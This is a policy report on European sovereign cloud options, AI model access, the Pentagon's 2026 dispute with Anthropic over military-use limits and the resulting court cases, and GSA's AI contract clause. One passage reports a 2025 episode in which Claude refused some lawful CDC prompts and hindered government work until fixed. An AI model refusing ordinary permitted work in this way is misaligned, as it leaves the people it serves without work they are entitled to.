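Large customers do not rely on either company for everything. The French electricity company EDF chose both Bleu and S3NS, and keeps nearly 80% of its data in its own data centres. Orange's business division is moving 70% of its internal systems to Bleu, according to Converge Digest, but keeps critical data on its own Cloud Avenue service. Timing may explain that choice as much as doubt about Bleu, because ANSSI had already approved a version of Cloud Avenue.

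### If Microsoft or Google stopped sending updates

An American order to stop supplying S3NS would not shut it down immediately, because S3NS's own staff run the service. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes it as independent of the rest of Google's systems. For example, Google could not close an official's account there.

S3NS would have difficulty fixing the next security flaw without an update from Google. Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, an entry in an online directory, reports that every Google update goes through a Thales-controlled test stage before installation. This lets S3NS reject a harmful update but doesn't help it write a missing one. Being able to read Google's source code would help, but maintaining that much code takes many more engineers than auditing it.

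S3NS might have little time to fix newly disclosed flaws. Brackett cites a Google Cloud report that attackers took an average of five days to exploit one, down from 32 a year earlier. S3NS could still get public fixes for the open-source software in its cloud, so the greatest risk would be in Google's own code.

Bleu would face the same problem, and ANSSI has yet to confirm that Bleu could run without Microsoft. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend services. That promise is useful only if the partners can get the code after an American order arrives. Abilian, a French open-source software company, scored Bleu against the Commission's sovereignty criteria and judged, with low confidence, that Bleu depends on Microsoft for the core software and updates it needs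 to keep running.

SecNumCloud's fourth condition requires a provider to maintain its service but does not specify how it should replace years of updates. The French model probably gives customers months to move elsewhere, far more than Anthropic's customers had in June 2026. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly a public body can move.

### The health data platform's long move off Azure

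Moving off a large company's cloud can be slow, as France's national health data platform shows. The state set up the platform, also known as the Health Data Hub, in 2019 to give researchers access to medical records, and put it on Azure. In November 2020 the health minister promised to move it within about two years, but it was still on Azure when that deadline passed.

France's Health Data Hub chose Microsoft Azure for its performance, expecting it to speed up the project, but the choice caused delays. The platform was supposed to hold a full copy of the national health insurance database. In 2022 it withdrew its request for permission to do so because of objections to its American host. In December 2023 the data protection authority, CNIL, allowed it to store one large research database on Azure for three years. CNIL regretted that no supplier outside the reach of foreign law could meet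 the project's needs in time.

CNIL's decision is the clearest French example of dependence affecting a regulator. CNIL had objected to the American host for years, then accepted it because the project had no ready alternative. Dependence wasn't the only cause, since the state could have paid for a suitable European service earlier.

In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry into public procurement that he could not guarantee that French data would stay out of American authorities' reach. He added that no such data had ever been disclosed to them, and that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded but must comply with valid ones.

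His answer described what the CLOUD Act had required since 2018, so it revealed no new legal risk. It mattered politically because his company had advertised its European data centres as a safeguard and now acknowledged their limits. A Sénat report later cited the inquiry's findings in support of a bill to protect more of the data that public buyers put in the cloud.

The government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the 2024 law covers the health platform. According to Mondaq, the platform is due to move to a SecNumCloud host by the end of 2026, six years after the minister's promise. A full 18-month exemption starting when the decree took effect would last until October 2027. The law and the decree achieved what the minister's promise had not because they set a standard and limited exemptions. By then, ANSSI had also approved more services, so the state had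 somewhere to move the data.

### Schleswig-Holstein's figures

Schleswig-Holstein wants to stop using Microsoft's products wherever it can. In April 2024 its government decided to make LibreOffice, an open-source office package, the standard on about 30,000 workstations. It also chose Open-Xchange and Thunderbird for e-mail and Nextcloud for shared files, and plans to replace Windows with Linux. Dataport, an IT provider owned by several northern German states, runs many of the state's systems, so after the change an American order to Microsoft would affect fewer of them.

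| Measure | State government's figure |
|---|---|
| Workplaces covered by the plan | About 30,000 |
| Mailboxes moved | More than 40,000, with over 100 million e-mails and calendar entries |
| Duration of the e-mail move | About six months, ending on 2 October 2025 |
| Workplaces moved to LibreOffice by December 2025 | Nearly 80%, leaving out the tax administration |
| One-off spending in 2026 | €9 million |
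| Licence fees saved in 2026 | More than €15 million |

If the state saves €15 million every year, it recovers the one-off cost of €9 million in about seven months. For each workplace, the one-off cost is about €300 and the saving is about €500 a year.

The true payback period is longer, because the €9 million covers only 2026 and leaves out earlier spending. The state also has to pay companies to support and improve the open-source software. If this work cost €5 million a year more than before, the net annual saving would fall to €10 million and the payback period would rise to about 11 months.

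Lost working time could matter more than either. If a working day costs the state €300 per employee, one lost day for each of 30,000 employees would cost another €9 million and lengthen the payback period to about 14 months. Ten lost days each would cost €90 million and lengthen it to more than six years. The state has not published an estimate of lost working time, so its official figures show that the licences were expensive but not how much the change cost overall.

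Staff lost some time and complained of faults and delays during the e-mail move. The digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, apologised to them in autumn 2025. The opposition Social Democrats disputed the significance of the 80% figure, arguing that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new software. About a fifth of workplaces still needed Word or Excel, often because specialist programs for particular public services work only with them.

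Munich is the usual example of a government reversing such a change. The city moved about 15,000 computers to Linux over a decade, but its council voted in 2017 to return to Windows, after a change of mayor and complaints about compatibility. Schleswig-Holstein has reduced this risk by changing office software and e-mail before the operating system. A later government could still reverse the policy, though it would have to buy the licences again and retrain staff.

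The state has also gained bargaining power, because it has already done most of the work of leaving Microsoft and can credibly threaten to finish. But Microsoft now has less business to lose there, and one German state was always too small to get Microsoft to change how it develops its AI.

### Sovereign clouds from the hyperscalers themselves

The large American cloud companies offer a third approach, a more isolated service that lets customers stay with them. Amazon opened its AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026 and plans to invest €7.8 billion in it by 2040. It has its own German companies, staff in the EU, and separate accounts, billing and networks. Amazon designed it to keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of AWS.

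This separation protects customers from some technical failures elsewhere in AWS, and keeps their data and the people who handle it in Europe. But Amazon is still the owner, so it remains subject to the CLOUD Act and to American orders to end a service, and it can replace the managers of companies it owns.

Google sells several degrees of separation. Patience (2026), in *S3NS & Sovereignty*, lists three products:

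- Data Boundary is Google's ordinary cloud with limits on where data may go.
- Dedicated is a separate cloud that a partner operates.
- Air-Gapped runs on isolated machines without a connection to Google or the internet.

S3NS uses the second model, and Thales is extending it to Germany. According to Aviation Defence Universe's *Thales announces strategic partnership with Google Cloud*, the German service is expected to be generally available by the end of 2026. Customers could then use the French and German sites as backups for each other. That would help after a fire or power failure but not after an American order to Google, because both sites depend on the same Google updates.

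Microsoft sells a version of Azure that customers run on their own premises, and in October it announced that it was adding AI to this version. Ducellier (2026), in *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local*, finds this useful for keeping services running but concludes that it does not resolve exposure to American law. Under the proposed Union assurance levels, auditors would have to decide how much such measures count. According to LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026), the draft's advantages for European companies may not survive in the final law.

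### Which AI models each option can run

A government that leaves an ordinary American cloud may also lose access to the strongest AI models, because developers usually offer these as remote services without handing over the weights. Coumaros explains that in France, a SecNumCloud provider has to know and audit all the data that enters and leaves its cloud, so a language model has to run inside that cloud.

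Copilot does not fit easily into this arrangement, because Bleu would have to be certain that data about how people use Copilot was not used to train a model outside Europe. Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, also sends data in both directions. A ministry that moves its documents to Bleu may therefore lose the assistant it used with them.

| Option | AI models | Main limitation |
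|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American cloud | The newest American models, along with many others | Washington or the supplier can withdraw a model at once |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Those that Amazon installs there | American owner, and fewer services than the main cloud |
| S3NS | Models that customers install themselves, with parts of Google's Vertex AI platform planned | New versions depend on Google |
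| Bleu | Models that customers install themselves, with other services planned | Copilot and AI Foundry are hard to approve |
| A government's own servers | Open-weight models | The government needs chips and specialist staff |

The choice of AI services should widen. Patience reports that S3NS's plans for the next 18 months include the foundations of Vertex AI, through which Google offers its models to developers. The data company Snowflake has said it intends to offer its platform, including its AI service Cortex, on Bleu, according to LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance* (2026). Neither plan guarantees that French ministries will get the latest Gemini or GPT model at the same time as other customers.

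A copy of an American model on S3NS's machines would be much safer from a sudden cut-off than access over the internet. An order like the one against Fable 5 could stop Google from sending the next version, but Google could not simply disable a copy that S3NS operated. The strongest models may arrive late, partly because the developer has to trust its partner to protect weights that may have cost billions of dollars to produce.

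Open-weight models avoid the problem because anyone can download them, and a government with suitable chips can run them on a SecNumCloud service or on its own servers. The strongest ones are Chinese and trail the best American models by some months. That gap probably matters little for drafting letters and summarising files, but it could matter a great deal for finding flaws in government software before attackers do. Running a Chinese model locally keeps documents out of China, though the model may still have political biases or hidden weaknesses.

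Mistral is the main European alternative, and it publishes some of its models openly. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use its models on infrastructure under French control. Mistral has also moved closer to Microsoft, which committed several billion dollars in July to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity. The two companies presented their alliance as a source of "sovereign" AI, but Clubic's *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* (2026) points out that the arrangement does not meet the French definition of the term. A Mistral model that is well protected on a ministry's own servers can therefore be exposed to American law when it runs on Azure. If Microsoft's payments become a large part of Mistral's income, Mistral may also find it harder to compete with Microsoft for government work.

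France is funding an alternative that uses no hyperscaler's cloud. *La France finance un consortium pour développer son cloud de confiance* (Loupia, 2026) reports a €20 million grant to Cloud Temple, Thales, Bull, Vates and the research agency CEA to build a cloud and AI service for sensitive data by the end of 2028. Amazon plans to spend 390 times as much on its European cloud, so the grant can support a specialised service but not a rival of similar breadth. *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud* (Boero, 2026) reports that OVHcloud has already obtained SecNumCloud approval for a new public cloud. This gives ministries a qualified option without an American cloud partner.

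Running an open-weight model also gives a government some of the control it might otherwise have to negotiate for. Its engineers can test a new version for as long as they like, keep the old one if the new one performs worse, and study failures without asking the developer for access. But they also have to do work that a supplier would normally do, such as finding faults and adding safeguards against misuse. A ministry without such engineers could oversee its own model less effectively than one it buys from an American company.

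## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can decide for itself how to use an open-weight model it runs, but when it buys access to a model, it has to accept the developer's acceptable-use policy or negotiate changes to it. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop the last two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused. The government then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and issued two supply-chain risk designations against it. Governments can add safeguards to AI products by requiring testing or incident reports when they buy them, but here the government used its buying power to try to remove safeguards.

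### How Claude reached classified systems

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, mostly through other companies. In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for the military. Palantir built Claude into its own platform and ran it on Amazon's cloud, in an environment the Pentagon had approved for secret data. Removing Claude would therefore mean changing Palantir's tools, but Amazon could keep hosting them with a different model.

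From March 2025, agencies could also use Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security work. Much of the public information about these arrangements comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that neither side disputed. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version before it goes into use. After that, Anthropic cannot change the model, switch it off or read what users type into it.

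Anthropic's limits on military use depended only on the customer's contractual promise to follow them. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted both limits for about two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

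### From contract talks to a ban

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon said that Anthropic would have to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but asked for assurances on the remaining two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by e-mail that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

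On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. American forces' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January had also strained relations. Media reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later wrote that a question from an Anthropic executive had made the Pentagon worry that the company might make its software stop working. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of its technology.

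Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defence. These threats contradict each other, since the government would be treating Claude as both too dangerous to use and essential to national defence.

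Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave those that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and forbade every military contractor, supplier and partner to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

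On 2 March Michael signed the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. The formal letters, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal.

### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft did

All three hyperscalers are military contractors, so Hegseth's ban would have applied to them. Taken literally, it would have stopped them from renting computers to Anthropic and from selling Claude in their online marketplaces, where Anthropic earns nearly half its revenue. The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, but the company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions" in 2026 revenue. The government therefore put the most pressure on Anthropic through its power over the company's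 business partners.

The hyperscalers based their response on the formal letters, which were narrower. In the first week of March, each said it would keep offering Claude to customers outside the Pentagon. Amazon added that it would help its military customers switch to other models on AWS, so it would keep the hosting income whichever model they chose. According to press reports, Amodei discussed the dispute with Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy, while some other investors tried to calm it.

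Of the three hyperscalers, Microsoft supported Anthropic most openly. On 10 March it filed a brief in the California case asking for a temporary block on the designation, arguing that contractors would otherwise have to rework products containing Claude at very short notice. In the second case, in Washington, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows no brief filed by any of the three under its own name. TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and one of them, the Information Technology Industry Council, has all three hyperscalers as members. Employees of Google and OpenAI also filed a brief, in a personal capacity.

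Direct military sales were too small to explain why Amazon and Google were so cautious. *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), a report by the think tank Common Wealth, puts the value of AWS's active Pentagon contracts in the 2025 financial year at about $573 million, and Google's at $18 million, though these figures may leave out sales through resellers. By the time of the dispute, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, about 14 times the value of AWS's contracts. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its court brief that Amazon and Google each owned at least 10% of its stock. The two companies were probably more concerned about the government's other powers, such as antitrust enforcement, export licences and trade policy, because an open fight with the president could have put their much larger commercial businesses at risk.

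Common Wealth argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can use the military's dependence on their clouds to win more favourable regulation. In this dispute, none of them is known to have threatened to reduce its services to the Pentagon to protect Anthropic. Such a threat would have been hard to believe, because it would have damaged the company's reputation with every other government customer, and the company could earn money from Anthropic's competitors on the same cloud.

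### How hard it was to stop using Claude

Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The government's personnel office blocked it on the evening of the president's order, and GSA removed it from its USAi platform. The Treasury had finished removing it by the end of the following week. These agencies mostly used Claude as a chatbot or as one of several models on a shared platform, so they had few programs to rewrite. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff on 2 March to identify where they depended on Claude and look for alternatives. By October the department was buying Claude again without competitive bidding.

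The military had more to replace because Claude was, according to press reports, the only advanced model on the Pentagon's classified networks until early 2026. A replacement had to pass the Pentagon's security tests, and contractors had to rebuild the tools and instructions they had written for Claude. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. She would reportedly consider exemptions for critical missions with no workable alternative.

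The war with Iran began the day after the president's order. According to press reports, American forces used Claude in the opening strikes through Palantir's Maven system, which helps identify and prioritise targets. This did not breach Hegseth's order, because he had allowed a transition period, but it shows that the Pentagon was relying in combat on a product whose maker it had just called a security risk.

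Continued use after March is weaker evidence of lock-in, because on 26 March Judge Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the two designations. When the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic had not lost its federal contracts, she replied that her injunction was the reason. But the injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and the second designation stayed in force throughout, so the Pentagon could have moved faster if speed had been its only concern.

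The government also wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on the model.

Leaving Anthropic was therefore hard enough that the military needed months, and the company's cooperation, to do it. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition. But leaving was not hard enough to make the Pentagon accept limits it disliked, because other developers were ready to supply models. The dispute tested only its dependence on one model. The Pentagon never had to consider leaving Amazon's cloud, which would have been much harder.

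### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his actions in different courts. The law firm Jones Walker explains that Congress requires challenges under the newer law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Military purchasing law, 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
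| Reach | National security systems | Purchasing across the government |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also manipulation that stops a product from working |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

The courts had already disagreed in the spring. Two weeks after Judge Lin's injunction, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation under the 2018 law. In its *Order* (2026), the court weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, and sided with the government. As a result, MeriTalk explained, contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts.

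In August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She pointed to the announcements, in which Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of arrogance. In his memo Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press". She also relied on the government's conduct, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. The government had threatened to declare Claude essential, kept negotiating after the designation and sought to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

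The government's case had also narrowed during the lawsuit. The government dropped Michael's earlier claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It also conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedure, because the rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

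She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's majority reached the opposite result in September under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. Its reasoning ran as follows:

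1. The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do what the government needs.
2. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do when it trains each version.
3. The Pentagon has to adopt new versions to keep up, so being unable to change an installed model does not remove the risk.
4. Motive does not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

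An episode from 2025 gives this reasoning some support. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nobody accused the company of bad faith. But a model trained to be cautious had hindered lawful government work, and an army might not have time to wait for a fix.

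The majority's reading is too broad. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a defence secretary could use the same reasoning against any of them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting on this point, read "manipulate" alongside surrounding words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deception, not a contractor's open insistence on its terms.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the older law, so the two rulings can largely stand together. But the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, while Judge Lin thought it had punished the company for criticising the government in public. She was also judging the two social media posts, which contain most of the hostile language, while the appeals court was reviewing the formal exclusion.

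The timing supports both explanations. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its military work, so the refusal probably started the conflict. But an ordinary contract dispute would have ended with the Pentagon switching to another product, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the department instead used a security law that is rarely applied. The publicity probably explains why the penalty went so far beyond ending a contract.

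On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), is that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also objects that he skipped the advance notice the law requires. The majority had called any such error harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change his mind.

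The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Until it acts, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

### What other developers agreed to

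Anthropic's rivals accepted the wording it had refused, although some obtained written statements on the same two subjects. Their full contracts are not public, so this account relies on company statements and press reports.

| Supplier | Date in 2026 | Reported terms for classified work |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | February, before the ban | All lawful uses |
| OpenAI | 27 February, hours after the ban | All lawful purposes, with clauses on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons |
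| Google | April | Any lawful government purpose, with a statement that the AI is not intended for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight |
| Microsoft, AWS and others | May | "Lawful operational use" |

OpenAI said that it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, it added a clause that the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons applies where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Anthropic wanted its limit to apply regardless of law or policy.

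If the Pentagon decided to let drones choose their own human targets, Anthropic's limit would still forbid using Claude for that. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, so a later change would not loosen them. Its protection therefore depends on how strict those rules were and who interprets them. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He had lost the business to OpenAI hours earlier, which is a reason to discount the insult, but the two companies' terms are still worded differently.

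Google's reported contract gives it no right to veto lawful operational decisions. All three companies that host and invest in Anthropic have thus agreed to supply the Pentagon on roughly the terms Anthropic rejected. GSA drafted a similar licence for civilian agencies.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither voters nor Congress chose Amodei. Joel Thayer, a fellow at a think tank close to the administration who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a vital supplier controlling lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they may do with their own systems.

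Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception. A commander facing a missile attack may have only minutes. A system that combines models from five developers might also have to follow five sets of private rules, each with its own definition of "surveillance". A supplier could plausibly enforce its rules, as Microsoft did against an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. But Anthropic could not turn off Claude on military systems the way Microsoft could turn off the services it ran.

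Anthropic agrees that the government makes military decisions. It argues that a manufacturer may say what its product cannot safely do, and that a customer who disagrees can buy something else. Amodei also argued that lawfulness is a weak limit on surveillance. American agencies can buy commercial data about people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine scattered records into detailed profiles of millions of people. Congress wrote much of the relevant law before AI made such profiling practical.

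The government can be right that it should choose its own tools and still be wrong to punish a company that will not supply them. The hardest point for Anthropic is its role as a subcontractor, because the Pentagon argued that declining to buy from Anthropic would not keep Claude out of other companies' products. Judge Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem. The Pentagon could also have specified in Palantir's contract which models to use.

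Judge Henderson said whichever company replaces Anthropic now faces a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security ...". Trade associations told the California court that their members feared the same treatment without any prior findings, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that such treatment would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers.

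The evidence that the punishment changed other developers' terms is mixed. xAI had agreed beforehand, and OpenAI must already have been negotiating, since it announced a deal within hours. In 2025, Google had dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that many were willing from the start. The later agreements could reflect fear of a designation, but each company also had a commercial reason to take the work Anthropic was losing.

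Any deterrent effect on developers would be clearest in the limits they never propose, which outsiders cannot observe. Anthropic kept both of its limits and its revenue continued to grow, but a court was blocking the harshest measures against it for most of that time. It also had thousands of customers with no connection to the military. A smaller developer that earned most of its income from defence contracts could not have afforded to refuse and wait for a judge.

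## The US government's contract clause for language models

On 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, GSA published a draft clause that would have made suppliers license their AI to civilian agencies for "any lawful Government purpose". Anthropic had just refused similar wording from the Pentagon. GSA rewrote the clause twice after suppliers, lawyers and civil-liberties groups objected. The version that took effect on 19 October is milder and deals mainly with government data, but it also lets agencies test suppliers' models themselves.

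The clause is 552.239-7001 in the GSA Acquisition Regulation, which supplements the general federal purchasing rules. *1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns* (Ramish and Colson, 2026) calls it the first such clause specifically about AI systems. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA wrote it for its government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, its main catalogue of approved suppliers. It does not bind an agency that negotiates its own contract outside GSA, as the Pentagon does for classified AI.

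### The guidance behind the clause

Much of the clause carries out instructions from two memos on AI that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. In one, OMB told agencies to prefer American products, avoid lock-in and stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In the other, it told them to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who receives a benefit, before using it and to assess its effects.

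In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency drops a model for breaking the principles, the supplier must pay for removing it. In December the Office of Management and Budget added documentation requirements and directed agencies to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

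GSA therefore could not delete the bias rules when suppliers complained about them. It had more freedom over the rest of the clause, such as the sections on testing, portable data and model changes.

### Three versions in seven months

GSA first included the clause in a routine update of the Supply Schedule and gave suppliers two weeks to comment. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reports that GSA then extended the deadline to 3 April and took the clause out of that update. GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, held a public listening session in July and accepted comments until 3 August.

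GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, which changes the terms of a whole category of contracts before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately and may add it to existing contracts (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison with the June draft. In the table, "no change reported" means that Will mentions no difference on that point. The other entries come from GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and from summaries of the later versions by Crowell & Moring, Wiley and PolicyRisk (*GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations*, 2026).

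| Subject | March draft | June revision | Text in force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted government use | Any lawful purpose, with no refusals based on the supplier's "discretionary policies" | Only the purposes and scope of the contract | No change reported |
| American-made systems | American systems only, with no foreign components | "Maximize" use of models that US companies develop and run; incidental foreign components allowed | Foreign-control rules remain, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
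| Training on government data | Banned | Banned | No change reported |
| "Unbiased AI" | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Contractor must ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Incident reporting | Confirmed or suspected security incidents within 72 hours, then daily updates | Security incidents within 72 hours, then daily updates | Material violations of the clause within 72 hours; no change reported on security incidents |
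| Disclosure | All AI systems within 30 days; existing documentation on request | Models and their suppliers within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract sets a date; no source code, weights or trade secrets | Documentation and testing methods still due on request |
| Suspension of the model | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing a model after termination for cause | Supplier pays, without a cap | Supplier pays after written notice and a chance to fix the problem, up to a percentage set by the contracting officer | Supplier pays up to 25% of the order |

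The ban on refusals was the most far-reaching part of the March draft. Most acceptable-use policies are discretionary, meaning no law requires them. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, a law firm's commentary, warned that the ban could override safety guardrails developers had built in. But GSA said suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer could probably have kept the refusals its model had learned in training, but would have had to remove separate filters that block requests.

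By June GSA had given up the demand. According to Venable (2026), another law firm, the remaining rights allowed agencies to operate the model, let staff and contractors use it, and connect it to government systems. Civilian agencies therefore got narrower rights than the Pentagon had obtained from its suppliers, though the same administration had set the policy of removing suppliers' limits. GSA has to attract hundreds of companies to its catalogue, and many of them only resell or build on other companies' models, so they could not have promised unrestricted use.

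### Testing a new model version

Suppliers regularly replace AI models, and a new version may handle an agency's work differently from the one the agency checked. The March draft told contractors to make a reasonable effort to offer the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. The final clause keeps this basic structure. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the technology commentator Zava (2026) praises this structure for combining notice of a change with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs. He argues that advance notice of a model's retirement is not enough without a chance to test the replacement.

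A contractor must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes a model's output more biased or less truthful, weakens the model's safety guardrails or reduces its performance. This notice can arrive after the change, so an agency may already have used the changed version for several days.

The right to compare versions is close to what the ministry in the first section's hypothetical example wanted from its supplier. GSA probably obtained this right because it negotiates for the whole government and because suppliers can easily grant it. Cloud companies commonly keep old and new models available together for months, since their commercial customers also need time to switch.

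However, the March draft contained a loophole that let the parties to an individual order agree to change the sections on data rights, portability and model changes. An agency that could not easily leave its supplier would be the least able to refuse changes the supplier requested.

### The four supplier roles

An AI product may involve several companies, but the government usually contracts with only one, the prime contractor. The others take on duties to the government only if the prime contractor writes those duties into its own agreements, a practice called flowdown. The June draft defined four roles and gave each its own flowdown clause. Crowell & Moring sets out the definitions. The last column of the table below matches the clause's main duties to the company best able to perform them.

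| Role | What the company does | Duties it is best placed to perform |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Developer | Designs, trains or releases the model | Explain how it tested the model and what biases it found |
| LLM System Operator | Hosts and runs the model | Keep government data in approved places and apart from other customers' data |
| LLM System Integrator | Chooses the model and adapts it to a task, for example with instructions and guardrails | Document the settings and the sources the model searches |
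| LLM Service Provider | Delivers the finished application to government staff | Let agencies export their data and report problems |

Suppose a benefits agency wants an assistant that summarises claims, and Google offers Gemini. Google trained the model, hosts it, configures it for government work and delivers the application, so it fills all four roles. If the agency buys through a reseller, the June draft would have made the reseller pass all four flowdown clauses to Google. If Google holds the contract itself, it owes the duties directly. In both cases, Google can answer every question about the product.

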